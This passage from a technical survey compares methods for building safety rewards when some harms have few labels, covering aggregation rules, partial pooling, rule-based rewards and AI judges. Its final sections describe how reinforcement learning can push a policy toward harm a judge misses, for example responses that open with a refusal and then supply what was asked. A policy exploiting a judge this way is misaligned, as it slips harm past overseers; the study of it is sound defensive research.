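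The argument works for a rule that guesses at random. But the theorem defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate better responses higher, which is a statement about accuracy. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1, which gives the highest possible entropy, and still rate the safer response higher every time. *ENCORE* also calls entropy a "smooth proxy for informativeness", so the method depends on the measured correlation, not the theorem.

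#### A rule for a rare harm

The correlation is least likely to hold for harms with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule for a rare harm gives 99% of responses a 1 ("safe") and 1% a 0. Its entropy is 0.056, compared with 1.61 for a rule that uses five ratings equally often. With $\tau=2$, the rare-harm rule gets about 2.2 times the weight of the five-rating rule.

But in about 98% of randomly chosen pairs, the rare-harm rule gives both responses the same rating, so it has no effect on their ranking at any weight. By the accuracy formula in *ENCORE*, which doesn't count ties as correct, even a perfect rare-harm rule would be about 2% accurate. Nearly all of its bracketed differences are also zero, so training would change its weight slowly. Low entropy therefore gives this rule a large weight, while the theoretical argument suggests a small one.

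In the remaining 2% of pairs, the large weight helps if the zeros mark real failures, but it makes the ranking worse if the scorer was trained on too few unsafe examples and gives zeros almost at random. A developer can't distinguish these cases by entropy, which is 0.056 in both. A scorer that rates everything safe because it never learned to recognise the harm would get the largest weight, even though it would never change a ranking.

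Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a partial reply in the extended version of the paper, *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*. They think a rule is unlikely to have constant ratings, since a capable language model would rarely give every response the same score. If it did, they add, the ratings might reflect a confident and correct judgement that every response satisfies the rule.

The first point is reasonable for broad rules such as respectful communication. It is weaker for a rare harm, because almost all responses are safe in that category, so a good rater should give almost constant ratings. The second point is true but doesn't help with the weights. A developer could avoid this problem by calculating entropy only on prompts that involve the harm, or by checking each rule's accuracy on a small set of human labels from its own category.

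### How an average can hide a failing category

Any weighted average can also let high scores in some categories outweigh a very low score in another, even when the weights are well chosen. Suppose ten scorers have equal weights. Response B, which gives tips on hiding injuries, scores 0 for self-harm and 1 in the nine other categories, so it averages 0.9. Training would favour it over a response that scores 0.85 in every category.

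Taking the lowest score instead would give Response B a zero. Safe RLHF's annotators followed the same rule across 14 categories. The drawback is again that errors in the separate judgements accumulate.

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, propose a rule between the average and the minimum. They call the problem constraint neglect, and they modify an existing version of GRPO called GDPO. In GDPO, each reward is first standardised within the group of responses, so that reward $j$ becomes $Z_j$ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The advantage of a response is the average of its $M$ standardised rewards. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

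$$A=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

As $k$ approaches zero, this approaches the average of the rewards, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the lowest reward. When $k$ is small, it is roughly the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of a response's rewards, so the penalty is larger when those rewards are more uneven.

Suppose four scorers each give Response A a standardised reward of 0.5. Response B gets 1.2, 1.2 and 1.1 from three of them and −1.5 from the self-harm scorer. Both averages are 0.5, so GDPO treats the two responses alike. RVPO still gives Response A 0.5, but it gives Response B 0.11 when $k$ is 0.5 and −0.81 when $k$ is 2. When $k$ is 2, nearly 99% of Response B's weight falls on the self-harm score, so the policy gains very little from improving the other three.

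#### What RVPO achieved

Montero and colleagues didn't test RVPO on harm categories. Their largest experiment used medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o mini marked as met or not met. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with five random seeds for each method and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters. Figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

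| Reward | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of separate criteria (GDPO) | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| One overall score | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.143 ± 0.117 |
| Lowest criterion only | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |

RVPO clearly beat GDPO's plain average, especially at the end of training, when GDPO's policies had lost most of their earlier gains. At its best point, RVPO led a single overall score by only 0.012, less than the variation between seeds, and with the 7-billion-parameter model the overall score ended slightly ahead (0.160 against 0.152). In the 14-billion-parameter runs, a plain average of separate criteria did worse than one score, so splitting the reward helped only with a suitable rule for combining the scores.

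With safety labels, the soft minimum risks giving extra weight to the least reliable scorer. A scorer trained on few labels makes larger errors, and some of these will produce the lowest score a response receives. Montero and colleagues tested this by corrupting the ratings on the weakest criterion in their smallest model. When they replaced its ratings with effectively coin flips, the criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 2.10 times under a strict minimum. HealthBench scores didn't change detectably in either case.

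A moderate $k$ limits the damage from random errors in one scorer, but scarce labels also cause systematic errors. For example, a self-harm scorer that learned to associate crisis lines with safety would overrate every response that includes one, and the policy could exploit this. RVPO doesn't protect against this error because it puts extra weight on low scores, and the error produces high ones. Montero and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover errors linked to a feature of the response.

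Standardising each reward creates a second problem for harm categories. When the policy answers a self-harm prompt, a fraud scorer might give all 16 responses scores between 0.98 and 0.99. Standardising makes these meaningless differences as large as the differences in the self-harm scores, and the soft minimum then picks out the lowest of them. RVPO leaves out criteria that don't apply to a prompt. A developer with per-category models would likewise have to decide which harms each prompt could involve, and a mistake could remove the one scorer that matters.

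### When a category needs different standards

One argument for separate scorers is that a shared scorer gives rare harms too little weight. Another is that its standard is wrong for some categories. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studies the explanations that moderation systems can show users of why a post is hateful. A faithful explanation often has to name the stereotype behind a joke or slur. General-purpose reward models tend to score such explanations lower because they have learned to treat offensive language as unsafe.

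To measure this, Vecchi and colleagues took 30,899 posts from an existing dataset in which people had written out the stereotype each post implies. Four language models explained each post three times, producing 370,788 explanations. The first prompt contained only the post's text. The second added whether annotators found the post offensive, and the third also added the target group and the stereotype. The reward models in the study gave systematically lower scores to explanations written with more context.

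Their own reward model keeps an existing one and changes how it uses its outputs. The existing model rates a response on several attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, and returns a list of scores $v$. HARM adds two small scorers, intended for offensive and non-offensive posts, and mixes their results:

$$R=\beta\sum_{s=1}^{2}p_s\;u_s^\top\big[\sigma(W_s v)\odot v\big]$$

The matrix $W_s$ determines how much scorer $s$ keeps of each attribute, $u_s$ turns the result into a score, and $\beta$ sets the overall scale. The symbol $\odot$ means item-by-item multiplication. The shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to 1 and also depend on $v$. In one version, an extra loss trains these shares to match how offensive people found the post. With 20 attributes, all of this would take fewer than 900 weights.

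Vecchi and colleagues trained HARM with the Bradley–Terry loss and report that it ranks explanations better than general-purpose reward models and judge models. For offensive posts, they assumed that an explanation written with more context is better. Their human checks supported this on average, but the results were noisy. A model trained on that assumption might learn to reward any mention of a stereotype, whether or not the post implies it. It would also score ordinary conversation poorly, so a developer would have to use it only to score explanations of hateful content.

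HARM is a good example of a category where one shared score gives the wrong order. It is less informative about label scarcity, because Vecchi and colleagues could generate as many training pairs as they needed.

### Fewer labels for each scorer

The main objection to per-category models is that splitting the labels leaves fewer for each scorer. Suppose a developer has 2,500 comparisons about fraud and 25 about self-harm. In the earlier calculation, 25 comparisons gave a standard error of 0.5 for the gap between two responses, ten times the error with 2,500. A separate self-harm model would also have to learn from those 25 comparisons what it could have learned from the fraud labels, such as that an answer can be polite and still give dangerous instructions. The single model is biased against the rare category, but the separate model has high variance, so its scores would change from one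 training run to the next.

Neither DR-IRL nor *ENCORE* tests this trade-off, because neither had a category with few labels. DR-IRL trained each reward model on 1,000 demonstrations, and *ENCORE* trained all ten heads on ratings of the same responses. A language model supplied the labels in both projects. Their results therefore support per-category scoring when a language model can judge each harm well enough to produce training data for it. They provide little guidance when it can't and the developer has only a few human labels.

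*ENCORE* uses a compromise, separate heads on a shared network. The network learns from every category, and each category has its own final layer. This helps if the shared network already contains the information each head needs. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built MRMBench, a benchmark that tests this for six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They froze existing reward models and trained one linear layer per quality to predict human labels from each model's internal representation.

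For the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the linear layer distinguished harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy. Wang and colleagues' baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained as a reward model on public preference data, reached 80.4%. UltraRM-13B had the highest accuracy on helpfulness (74.5%) but only 54.5% on harmlessness. A second reward model also got exactly 54.5%, which suggests that a model gets this accuracy by giving every response the same label.

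Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty capturing several qualities at once. This seems less like a general limit given that GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B was also among the best on helpfulness, at 71.1%. What a reward model retains may depend mostly on its training data. The results still show that a single linear layer can recover a lot from a good shared network. But MRMBench treats harmlessness as one quality instead of dividing it by kind of harm, and the harmlessness layer had 12,215 training examples, while a head for a rare harm might have 25.

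### Sharing strength between categories

Statisticians have a standard way to handle groups with very different amounts of data, called partial pooling. It takes a weighted average of a category's own estimate and the estimate from all categories together, and the weight depends on how much data the category has. For a score difference in a category with $n$ labels, the pooled estimate could be

$$\hat d_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{n}{n+50}\,\hat d_{\text{own}}+\frac{50}{n+50}\,\hat d_{\text{shared}}$$

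The category's own estimate gets a third of the weight with 25 labels and 98% with 2,500. A rare category's score therefore comes mostly from the other categories, and a common category's score barely changes.

The constant 50 is only an illustration, but it has a meaning. It is the variance of a single observation divided by the variance of the true differences between categories. In the earlier example, where 80% of annotators prefer one response, the first of these is $1/(0.8\times0.2)=6.25$. A constant of 50 then implies that a category's true score gap typically differs from the shared one by about 0.35 points. If that is right, and the shared estimate is itself precise, the typical errors are:

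| Labels in the category | Weight on its own estimate | Error of own estimate | Error of shared estimate | Error of pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 250 | 83% | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 2,500 | 98% | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With 25 labels, the shared estimate is better than the category's own, and the pooled estimate is better than both. With 2,500, pooling makes almost no difference. A developer could apply the same formula to reward models by training one shared model and a separate model for each category, then averaging the shared and category scores for each response. The scores would first need to be on a common scale, because the scale of a Bradley–Terry model's scores depends partly on how long the model trained.

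The per-category systems above share information in other ways. DR-IRL starts each reward model from the same language model, ENCORE trains one network for all its heads, and HARM reuses another model's attribute scores. None of them adjusts how much it shares based on how many labels each category has, although label counts are easy to obtain.

Partial pooling works badly for a category that is unlike the rest. In the fraud and self-harm example, the shared model scored the less detailed response 4.6 points higher. Suppose the more detailed response is safer for self-harm, and the category's own labels correctly put the difference at −2. With 25 labels, the pooled difference is 2.4, so the wrong response still scores higher. The sign becomes correct only after about 115 labels. A developer could lower the constant for a category where the two estimates clearly disagree, but 25 noisy labels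 may be too few to distinguish a real exception from chance.

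## Replacing labels with written rules and AI judges

In the last example, the pooled score ranked the two self-harm responses correctly only after the category had about 115 labels. A developer could instead write a rule that a reply to someone who is hurting themselves should ask about their situation and suggest ways to get through the next hour. If a judge model can apply that rule, it can rank the two responses without any self-harm labels.

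The case for written rules is strongest for rare harms. A rule covers a rare harm as soon as someone writes it, while labels for that harm may never accumulate, because few users raise the subject and a well-trained policy seldom gives an unsafe answer. A rule can also settle questions that labels leave open. In the earlier example of 100 self-harm pairs, a rule can state that tips for concealing self-harm are unsafe even when the response also includes a crisis line.

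Labels can also record the wrong standard. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an experiment at OpenAI in which annotators ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some favoured responses with a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other countries. To correct this in a labelled dataset, a developer has to find and relabel the affected responses. With a written rule, they can change one line, for example to require a service in the user's own country.

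When written rules replace labels, the judge model has to recognise a rare harm from what it already learned rather than from labelled examples.

### Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI's method starts with two documents. One defines unsafe requests in four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The other sets out how the model should respond. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, which suits requests about self-harm, also acknowledges the user's emotional state. The model should answer all other requests, including those that only mention harmful material, such as classifying a hateful post.

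Mu and colleagues broke these instructions into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it contains a short apology, criticises the user's request, or provides what the user asked for. They had observed that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they grade a response against a long set of instructions. A language model judges each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. Other features, such as the probability that a response is an ideal refusal, combine several propositions.

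The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt and $c$ is the response. To fit the weights $w_i$, a language model wrote four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. The rules determine how the four should rank, so people didn't have to label them. For every pair in which $a$ should rank above $b$, training minimises

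$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

This example uses made-up numbers for the self-harm pair. The helpfulness model gives Response A 0.5 and Response B 2.0, because B does what the user asked. Without any rules, the loss is 2.5. The rules add two propositions: the response contains forbidden content (weight −4), and it acknowledges the user's feelings (weight 1). The grader gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.95 for A, and 0.97 and 0.10 for B. Adding the weighted probabilities to the helpfulness scores gives totals of 1.37 for A and −1.78 for B, so the loss falls to zero.

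Each type of response has only about 20 features, so fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The only human labels were on 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained a policy on human safety ratings. Annotators rated four responses to each of the same prompts, roughly 27,000 responses in total.

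#### What the rules achieved

Researchers on the team then graded responses from three policies without knowing which policy produced each one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
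| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained with rules had the highest F1, but the policy with no safety training came close, so F1 is a poor measure of safety here. The percentages in the first column correspond to 9 unsafe responses out of 330 with rules and 21 without safety training. Only 70 of the test prompts required a refusal. If all nine unsafe responses came from those prompts, the policy trained with rules failed on about one in eight of them.

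On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, OpenAI's own automatic grader marked 30.7% of responses unsafe without safety training, 4.0% after training with rules and 0.2% after training with human ratings. The rules prevented fewer unsafe responses than the human ratings but avoided most of the over-refusal.

The over-refusal came partly from the human labels. Annotators had rated too few refusals of harmless requests as bad, so the first policy trained on their labels refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues had to repair the data before training again. When they cut the human ratings to 518 responses, the policy did slightly worse on safety and over-refusal. This is the fairest comparison for a developer with few labels, though different people labelled the two sets of 518.

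Written rules need a capable model to grade responses against them. The largest grader, comparable in size to GPT-4, judged 93.6% of propositions correctly, compared with 43.8% for the smallest. The 93.6% figure is probably too high, because the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 responses they used to measure its accuracy.

The method also needs prompts about each harm. A rule can be used to score a rare harm immediately, but the policy learns from the rule only when it is trained on suitable prompts. Mu and colleagues found their prompts with a moderation model that could already detect the four areas, and they note that a developer without one may need more labels. Their policy's soft refusals were poor at first, even though the rules covered them, and improved when a larger share of the training prompts required one.

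### Choosing rules for each pair

Covering many harms requires a long list of rules, most of them irrelevant to any one response. ENCORE gave each rule a fixed weight for the whole dataset, which worked badly for rules about rare harms. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) choose the rules separately for each pair of responses.

They generated 400 safety rules with GPT-4 and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For a prompt $x$ with responses $A$ and $B$, they pick the five rules with the highest values of

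$$\big|\psi_i(x,A)-\psi_i(x,B)\big|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

where $\psi_i$ is a language model's rating from 0 to 1 under rule $u_i$. The first term is large when the rule separates the two responses, and the second is large when the rule's text resembles the prompt. For the self-harm pair, a rule against helping people hurt themselves might rate Response A at 0.95 and Response B at 0.10, a gap of 0.85. A rule about copyright would rate both the same, so it would drop out.

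Rating every pair of responses under 100 rules takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues trained a classifier, the Rule Adapter, to predict which five rules to use. They labeled the response with the higher average rating under those five rules as preferred, then trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, called RAMO, on these preferences.

Choosing the rules with the largest gaps for each pair suits rare harms better than fixed weights do. A rule that matters in one pair out of a thousand can count fully in that pair without affecting the others. Li and colleagues also prove that choosing the largest gaps gives the most information about the true preference. This holds only if a rule with a larger gap is more likely to be right. If a judge confidently misreads a harm, it produces a large gap in the wrong direction, and the method would select that rule first.

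Random errors in the ratings can also determine which rules get selected. Suppose 95 of the 100 rules are irrelevant to a pair, and the errors give each of them a gap with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of these gaps will typically be about 0.27, enough to displace a relevant rule with a real gap of 0.2. The similarity term reduces this risk when the prompt mentions the harm. It helps less with questions like the earlier one about a breezy balcony, because the wording doesn't resemble a rule about dangerous falls.

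RAMO, which has 8 billion parameters, had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard on 25 January 2025, ahead of more than 160 models, some of them far larger. Li and colleagues used it to train two small Llama models with PPO and report that both became safer. The leaderboard result shows that preferences labelled entirely by language models can train a strong reward model. It doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing rules for each pair, because the models differ in many other ways. It also doesn't show how accurate RAMO is on individual harms.

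### A reward model that reads the definitions

RAMO learns from rules during training but doesn't read them when it scores a response, so a new rule means new preference labels and another round of training. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built a reward model that takes the definitions of harm as part of its input. A developer can add a category or change its wording without retraining. The model, called CSRM, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that reads the conversation, the response and a list of definitions, then answers "safe" or "unsafe". Its score is the log odds of the answer:

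$$s=\ln\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})}$$

CSRM is trained with two losses. A classification loss rewards the correct answer. A Bradley–Terry loss with a margin compares the scores of one response under a strict and a lenient version of the same definition. For example, a strict definition of self-harm content might forbid any discussion of methods, while a lenient one forbids only instructions. The response should be at least as safe under the lenient definition, so training pushes its score there above its score under the strict one.

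#### Varying the definitions

Earlier safety classifiers learned from fixed definitions and often ignored new ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept real conversations from existing datasets but varied the definitions. For each conversation, a language model invented one new category that the response would violate and one that it wouldn't. The researchers added these to the list of categories or left them out, and dropped some of the original categories at random. The correct answer is "unsafe" only if the list contains a category that the response violates, so the classifier has to read the list.

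For the second objective, Jiang and colleagues needed pairs of strict and lenient definitions. A language model split each harm into narrower kinds and ordered them by severity. It then wrote definitions that forbade the most severe kind, the two most severe kinds, and so on. Rewritten definitions often didn't behave as intended, so the researchers tested each pair on conversations known to be unsafe. A classifier marked the conversations that violated the lenient definition, nearly all of which should also violate the strict one. The researchers kept a pair only if they were 95% confident that the true share violating both was above 95%.

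This test needs at least 59 conversations to reach the required confidence, even if every one passes, because $0.95^{58}$ is still slightly above 0.05. A harm category with fewer than 59 suitable examples therefore can't contribute any pairs. CSRM can still take a definition of such a harm as input, but it has to apply what it learned from more common harms. The researchers inspected 100 of the pairs that had passed and agreed with the intended order for 85.

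#### Calibration and ordering

The table shows how the two kinds of variation affected the results. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. CoSApien is a test that uses unusual sets of rules, such as those of a game developer or film producer, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. The ordering test is to identify under which of two definitions the same response is safer.

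| Model | Calibration error, BeaverTails | Calibration error, CoSApien | F1, CoSApien | Ordering, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.840 | 65.1% |
| CSRM, neither kind | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.824 | 58.3% |
| CSRM, strictness only | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.815 | 76.2% |
| CSRM, both | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.946 | 78.2% |

Varying the strictness accounts for most of the gain in ordering. Jiang and colleagues also credit it with most of the gain in calibration. On these two datasets, however, calibration improved more when they added the invented categories. (On a third dataset, WildGuardMix, strictness helped and the invented categories made calibration slightly worse.)

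Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the pairs for the ordering test with the same procedure as the training pairs. The test therefore measures whether CSRM learned the intended order, and they don't claim that it would do as well on pairs built differently. Reinforcement learning also needs a different comparison, between several responses under one definition. CSRM reached 76.3% on human comparisons of that kind from Safe RLHF, but its training data included other comparisons from the same project.

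CSRM's judgments also depend partly on a built-in notion of harm, regardless of the definitions it is given. Jiang and colleagues tested it on responses that each violated a single category, and it marked 84.3% of them as unsafe. Deleting the category's definition lowered this rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing the definition with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8. Developers can therefore relax a rule more effectively by stating what is permitted than by deleting the definition.

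CSRM favoured helpfulness when used as a reward for training policies. Jiang and colleagues used it to train a small Mistral model for each of five sets of rules, and compared the results with policies trained on scores from the original Llama model. With online reinforcement learning, the CSRM policies had better combined scores for safety and helpfulness but were less safe for all five sets. Jiang and colleagues didn't study whether a policy could exploit the definitions by causing the harm without literally violating the rules.

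### How developers build these rewards now

Recent work shows three ways to turn written rules into a reward at large scale. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) reports training reasoning models with up to 671 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026) covers the company's first open-weight model, a 501-billion-parameter model.

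| Source | What the judge reads | Reward | How it covers different harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Prompt and final answer | Safety grade multiplied by helpfulness grade | A specification for each category |
| Sun and colleagues | Prompt, reasoning and answer | Sum of four grades | Guidelines for each prompt |
| Reflection | Prompt and response, with extra context for some tasks | Pass or fail | Training tasks for every category in its rules |

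#### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

In OpenAI's method, every prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a specification that defines unsafe answers. One grader gives the answer a safety grade $s$ from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another gives it a helpfulness grade $h$, also from 0 to 1, and the reward is $r=h\cdot s$. An answer can get a high helpfulness grade by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives when it can't.

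Suppose Response A to the self-harm prompt gets $s=1$ and $h=0.8$, and Response B gets $s=0$ and $h=1$. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.8 and 0. A curt "I can't help with that" might get $s=1$ and $h=0.2$, for a reward of 0.2. The product ranks Response A above the curt refusal, which a reward for refusing would not. It also ranks a minor violation above the curt refusal, since an answer with $s=0.6$ and $h=1$ earns 0.6. The reward therefore depends heavily on where the grader draws the line between minor and severe violations, and the grader is most likely to misplace that line when the harm is rare.

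In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues report that their method produced safer answers than refusal training on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety was about the same on plainly harmless or malicious requests, and the answers were more helpful. More than half of the roughly 9,000 safety-related ChatGPT prompts in the test were about illicit wrongdoing, so the overall results depend heavily on that category. If the grader gets only the specification for the prompt's category, it may miss harms from other categories, as DR-IRL's reward models could.

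#### Writing guidelines for each prompt

Sun and colleagues produce separate instructions for each harmful prompt. Before training, a language model writes what good safety reasoning about the prompt should include, what harmful content an answer might contain, and what safe advice would help. GPT-4o then gives four grades: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two are consistent, and whether the answer is useful. The reward is the sum of the four grades, weighted equally by default.

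Such guidelines can include details about a rare harm that a general rule leaves out. But if the language model that writes them omits a danger, the grader may miss it too.

SAVeR² helped most with the safety of the model's reasoning. On a benchmark that grades this, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.9% when trained with SAVeR² and 27.3% when trained with GRPO and a single safety grade. On one test of disguised harmful prompts, the single grade did slightly better, with 99.2% safe answers compared with 98.4% for SAVeR². Removing the harmful-content grade, one of the four SAVeR² uses, cut the share of safe answers on that test to 66.4%, while removing either the reasoning or the consistency grade left it at around 90%.

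Sun and colleagues use a separate set of grades for harmless prompts, which reward the model for recognising that a request is harmless and answering it well. Adding these grades reduced the policy's refusal rate on harmless requests that sounded harmful from 47.7% to 22.3%, though the original model had refused only 4.7%. The policy's average safety score also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

#### Giving the judge more context

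For Beam, Reflection varied what the judge reads by task. In longer conversations, the judge also receives the earlier turns. For a disguised harmful request, it receives the request stated plainly. When the policy uses software tools, the judge receives the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action. This extra information makes the judge's task easier than the policy's, because the policy has to recognise the disguise itself.

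The reward is simpler than in the other two methods. The policy passes if it answers a harmless request, or if it refuses a harmful one or redirects the user. Otherwise it fails. Someone has to decide in advance whether each request is harmful, so the method replaces labels on responses with labels on prompts. This requires fewer labels, because one label covers every response the policy writes to that prompt. But a pass-or-fail reward gives Response A the same score as a curt refusal.

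Reflection collected training tasks for every harm category in its rules from language models and human suppliers. It dropped tasks that the policy already handled reliably, which left more training time for difficult harms, including rare ones. The mix had five harmful tasks for every harmless one. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The mix may have contributed, since Mu and colleagues found that a higher ratio of harmful to harmless prompts improves safety but increases over-refusal. A later stage, which combined this model with one trained for coding and reasoning, reversed much of both changes.

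The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over harm categories. Averaging by category gives a rare harm as much weight as a common one. However, the evaluation judge was set up similarly to the training judge, so it could miss the same failures.

### Whether training exploits what the judge misses

The main objection to AI judges is that if a judge has fixed blind spots, the policy has thousands of chances to find them. Training might remove the harm the judge recognises and leave the rest, or it might increase the harm the judge misses. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in *Jev-as-a-Reward* to distinguish between these outcomes.

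Jev is a commercial AI judge that gives the probability of "yes" for a fixed yes-or-no question, in this case whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm. If $p$ is that probability, Jev's confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. A developer can accept verdicts with confidence of at least 0.93 and send the other responses to a stronger judge. A harmful response that Jev labels safe at or above that threshold is a confident miss, and it never reaches the stronger judge.

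Before any training, Jev confidently rated as safe 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11.2%. It did not confidently flag any harmless responses. Appending a claim that a response was safe rarely changed Jev's verdict, unlike with the reward models in the ETH Zürich experiment. But other judges made similar errors. LlamaGuard-3 missed 15 of the same 30 responses, when about 3 would be expected if the two judges' errors were independent. This overlap makes disagreement between judges less useful for detecting errors.

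Lee and colleagues track two rates during training. A separate reference judge decides which responses are harmful. Both rates cover only responses to harmful prompts:

$$\text{gate-pass rate}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{harmful responses}},\qquad \text{passed-harm rate}=\frac{\text{confident misses}}{\text{all responses}}$$

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses early in training, of which 1,000 are harmful and 150 are confident misses. The gate-pass rate is 15% (150 of 1,000) and the passed-harm rate is 1.5% (150 of 10,000). If later only 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and 50 are confident misses, the gate-pass rate rises to 50% while the passed-harm rate falls to 0.5%. Lee and colleagues call this concentration, because less harm gets through but confident misses make up a larger share of the harm that remains. If confident misses instead rise to 250, the passed-harm rate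 rises to 2.5%. They call this escape, meaning that training has moved the policy towards harm that the judge can't detect.

#### When harm escaped

The experiments used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. Qwen3Guard was the main reference judge, and gpt-oss-120b was the second.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Runs | Change in passed-harm rate |
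|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability that the response is safe | 11 | Fell in all 11, significantly in 7 |
| Jev's verdict, rounded to 0 or 1 | 2 | Rose significantly in both, by 1.5 and 1.7 points |
| Probability from WildGuard, an open safety classifier | 2 | Flat by the main reference; rose in both by the second, significantly in one |

Using Jev's probability as the reward usually led to concentration. In the main Llama run, the passed-harm rate fell from 1.48% to 0.54%. Rounding the same probability to 0 or 1 led to escape. HarmBench, a standard test, wouldn't have revealed the escape, because the share of harmful requests that succeeded on it still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

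One likely reason is that rounding discards the difference between a response that Jev scores as 45% likely to be harmful and one it scores as 2% likely. Both get full reward, so training doesn't push the policy away from the border. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group in which every response gets the same reward. With rounded rewards, this happened in 92% of Llama's groups on harmful prompts, compared with 70–75% with probabilities. Pass-or-fail rewards such as Beam's may have the same problem, though the experiment tested rounding only on Llama, and Beam's judge has more information and its policy is more than 60 times larger.

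Measured against the main reference, the passed-harm rate rose significantly only for medical and mental-health prompts, by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs. It rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points for all other prompts. Measured against the second reference, the change on health prompts was not significant, and the researchers decided to separate these prompts from the rest only after seeing the data. The difference still suggests that developers should calculate both rates for each harm category.

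With WildGuard, most of the additional missed harm came from responses that began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A reply that gives a crisis line and then offers concealment tips has the same structure. The main reference judge labelled only 18 of 310 responses with this structure unsafe, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed the problem.

#### Checking the judges against people

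The reference judges make mistakes too. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from late in the Llama runs that used Jev's probability. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, the annotators judged only 13.3% to be harmful. The true level of missed harm was probably much lower than the reference judges' results suggested. However, the annotators agreed only weakly with each other, with a kappa of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

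Ten confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final human label. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and two much stronger models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5, caught only one. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the two annotators did not initially agree on "harmful" for any of them. Some may be borderline cases that a general question about harm can't settle. A specific written rule might help both people and AI judges decide these cases, but Lee and colleagues didn't test that.

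A developer with few human labels for a rare harm could use them to check responses that the judge confidently passes. If 300 randomly chosen passes in one category contain no harmful responses, the true rate of harmful responses among such passes is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The sample has to come from the current policy, because training changes the kinds of responses it writes. The developer also needs to repeat the check when the supplier changes the judge. Two versions of Jev agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in each test dataset, but disagreement on even 1% of verdicts could include most of those on a rare harm.

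## Estimating uncertainty and acting on it

Even checking a judge's verdicts requires human labels for the harm in question, and some harms may never have enough. A developer can instead accept the shortage, estimate how uncertain each score is, and let uncertain scores influence training less.

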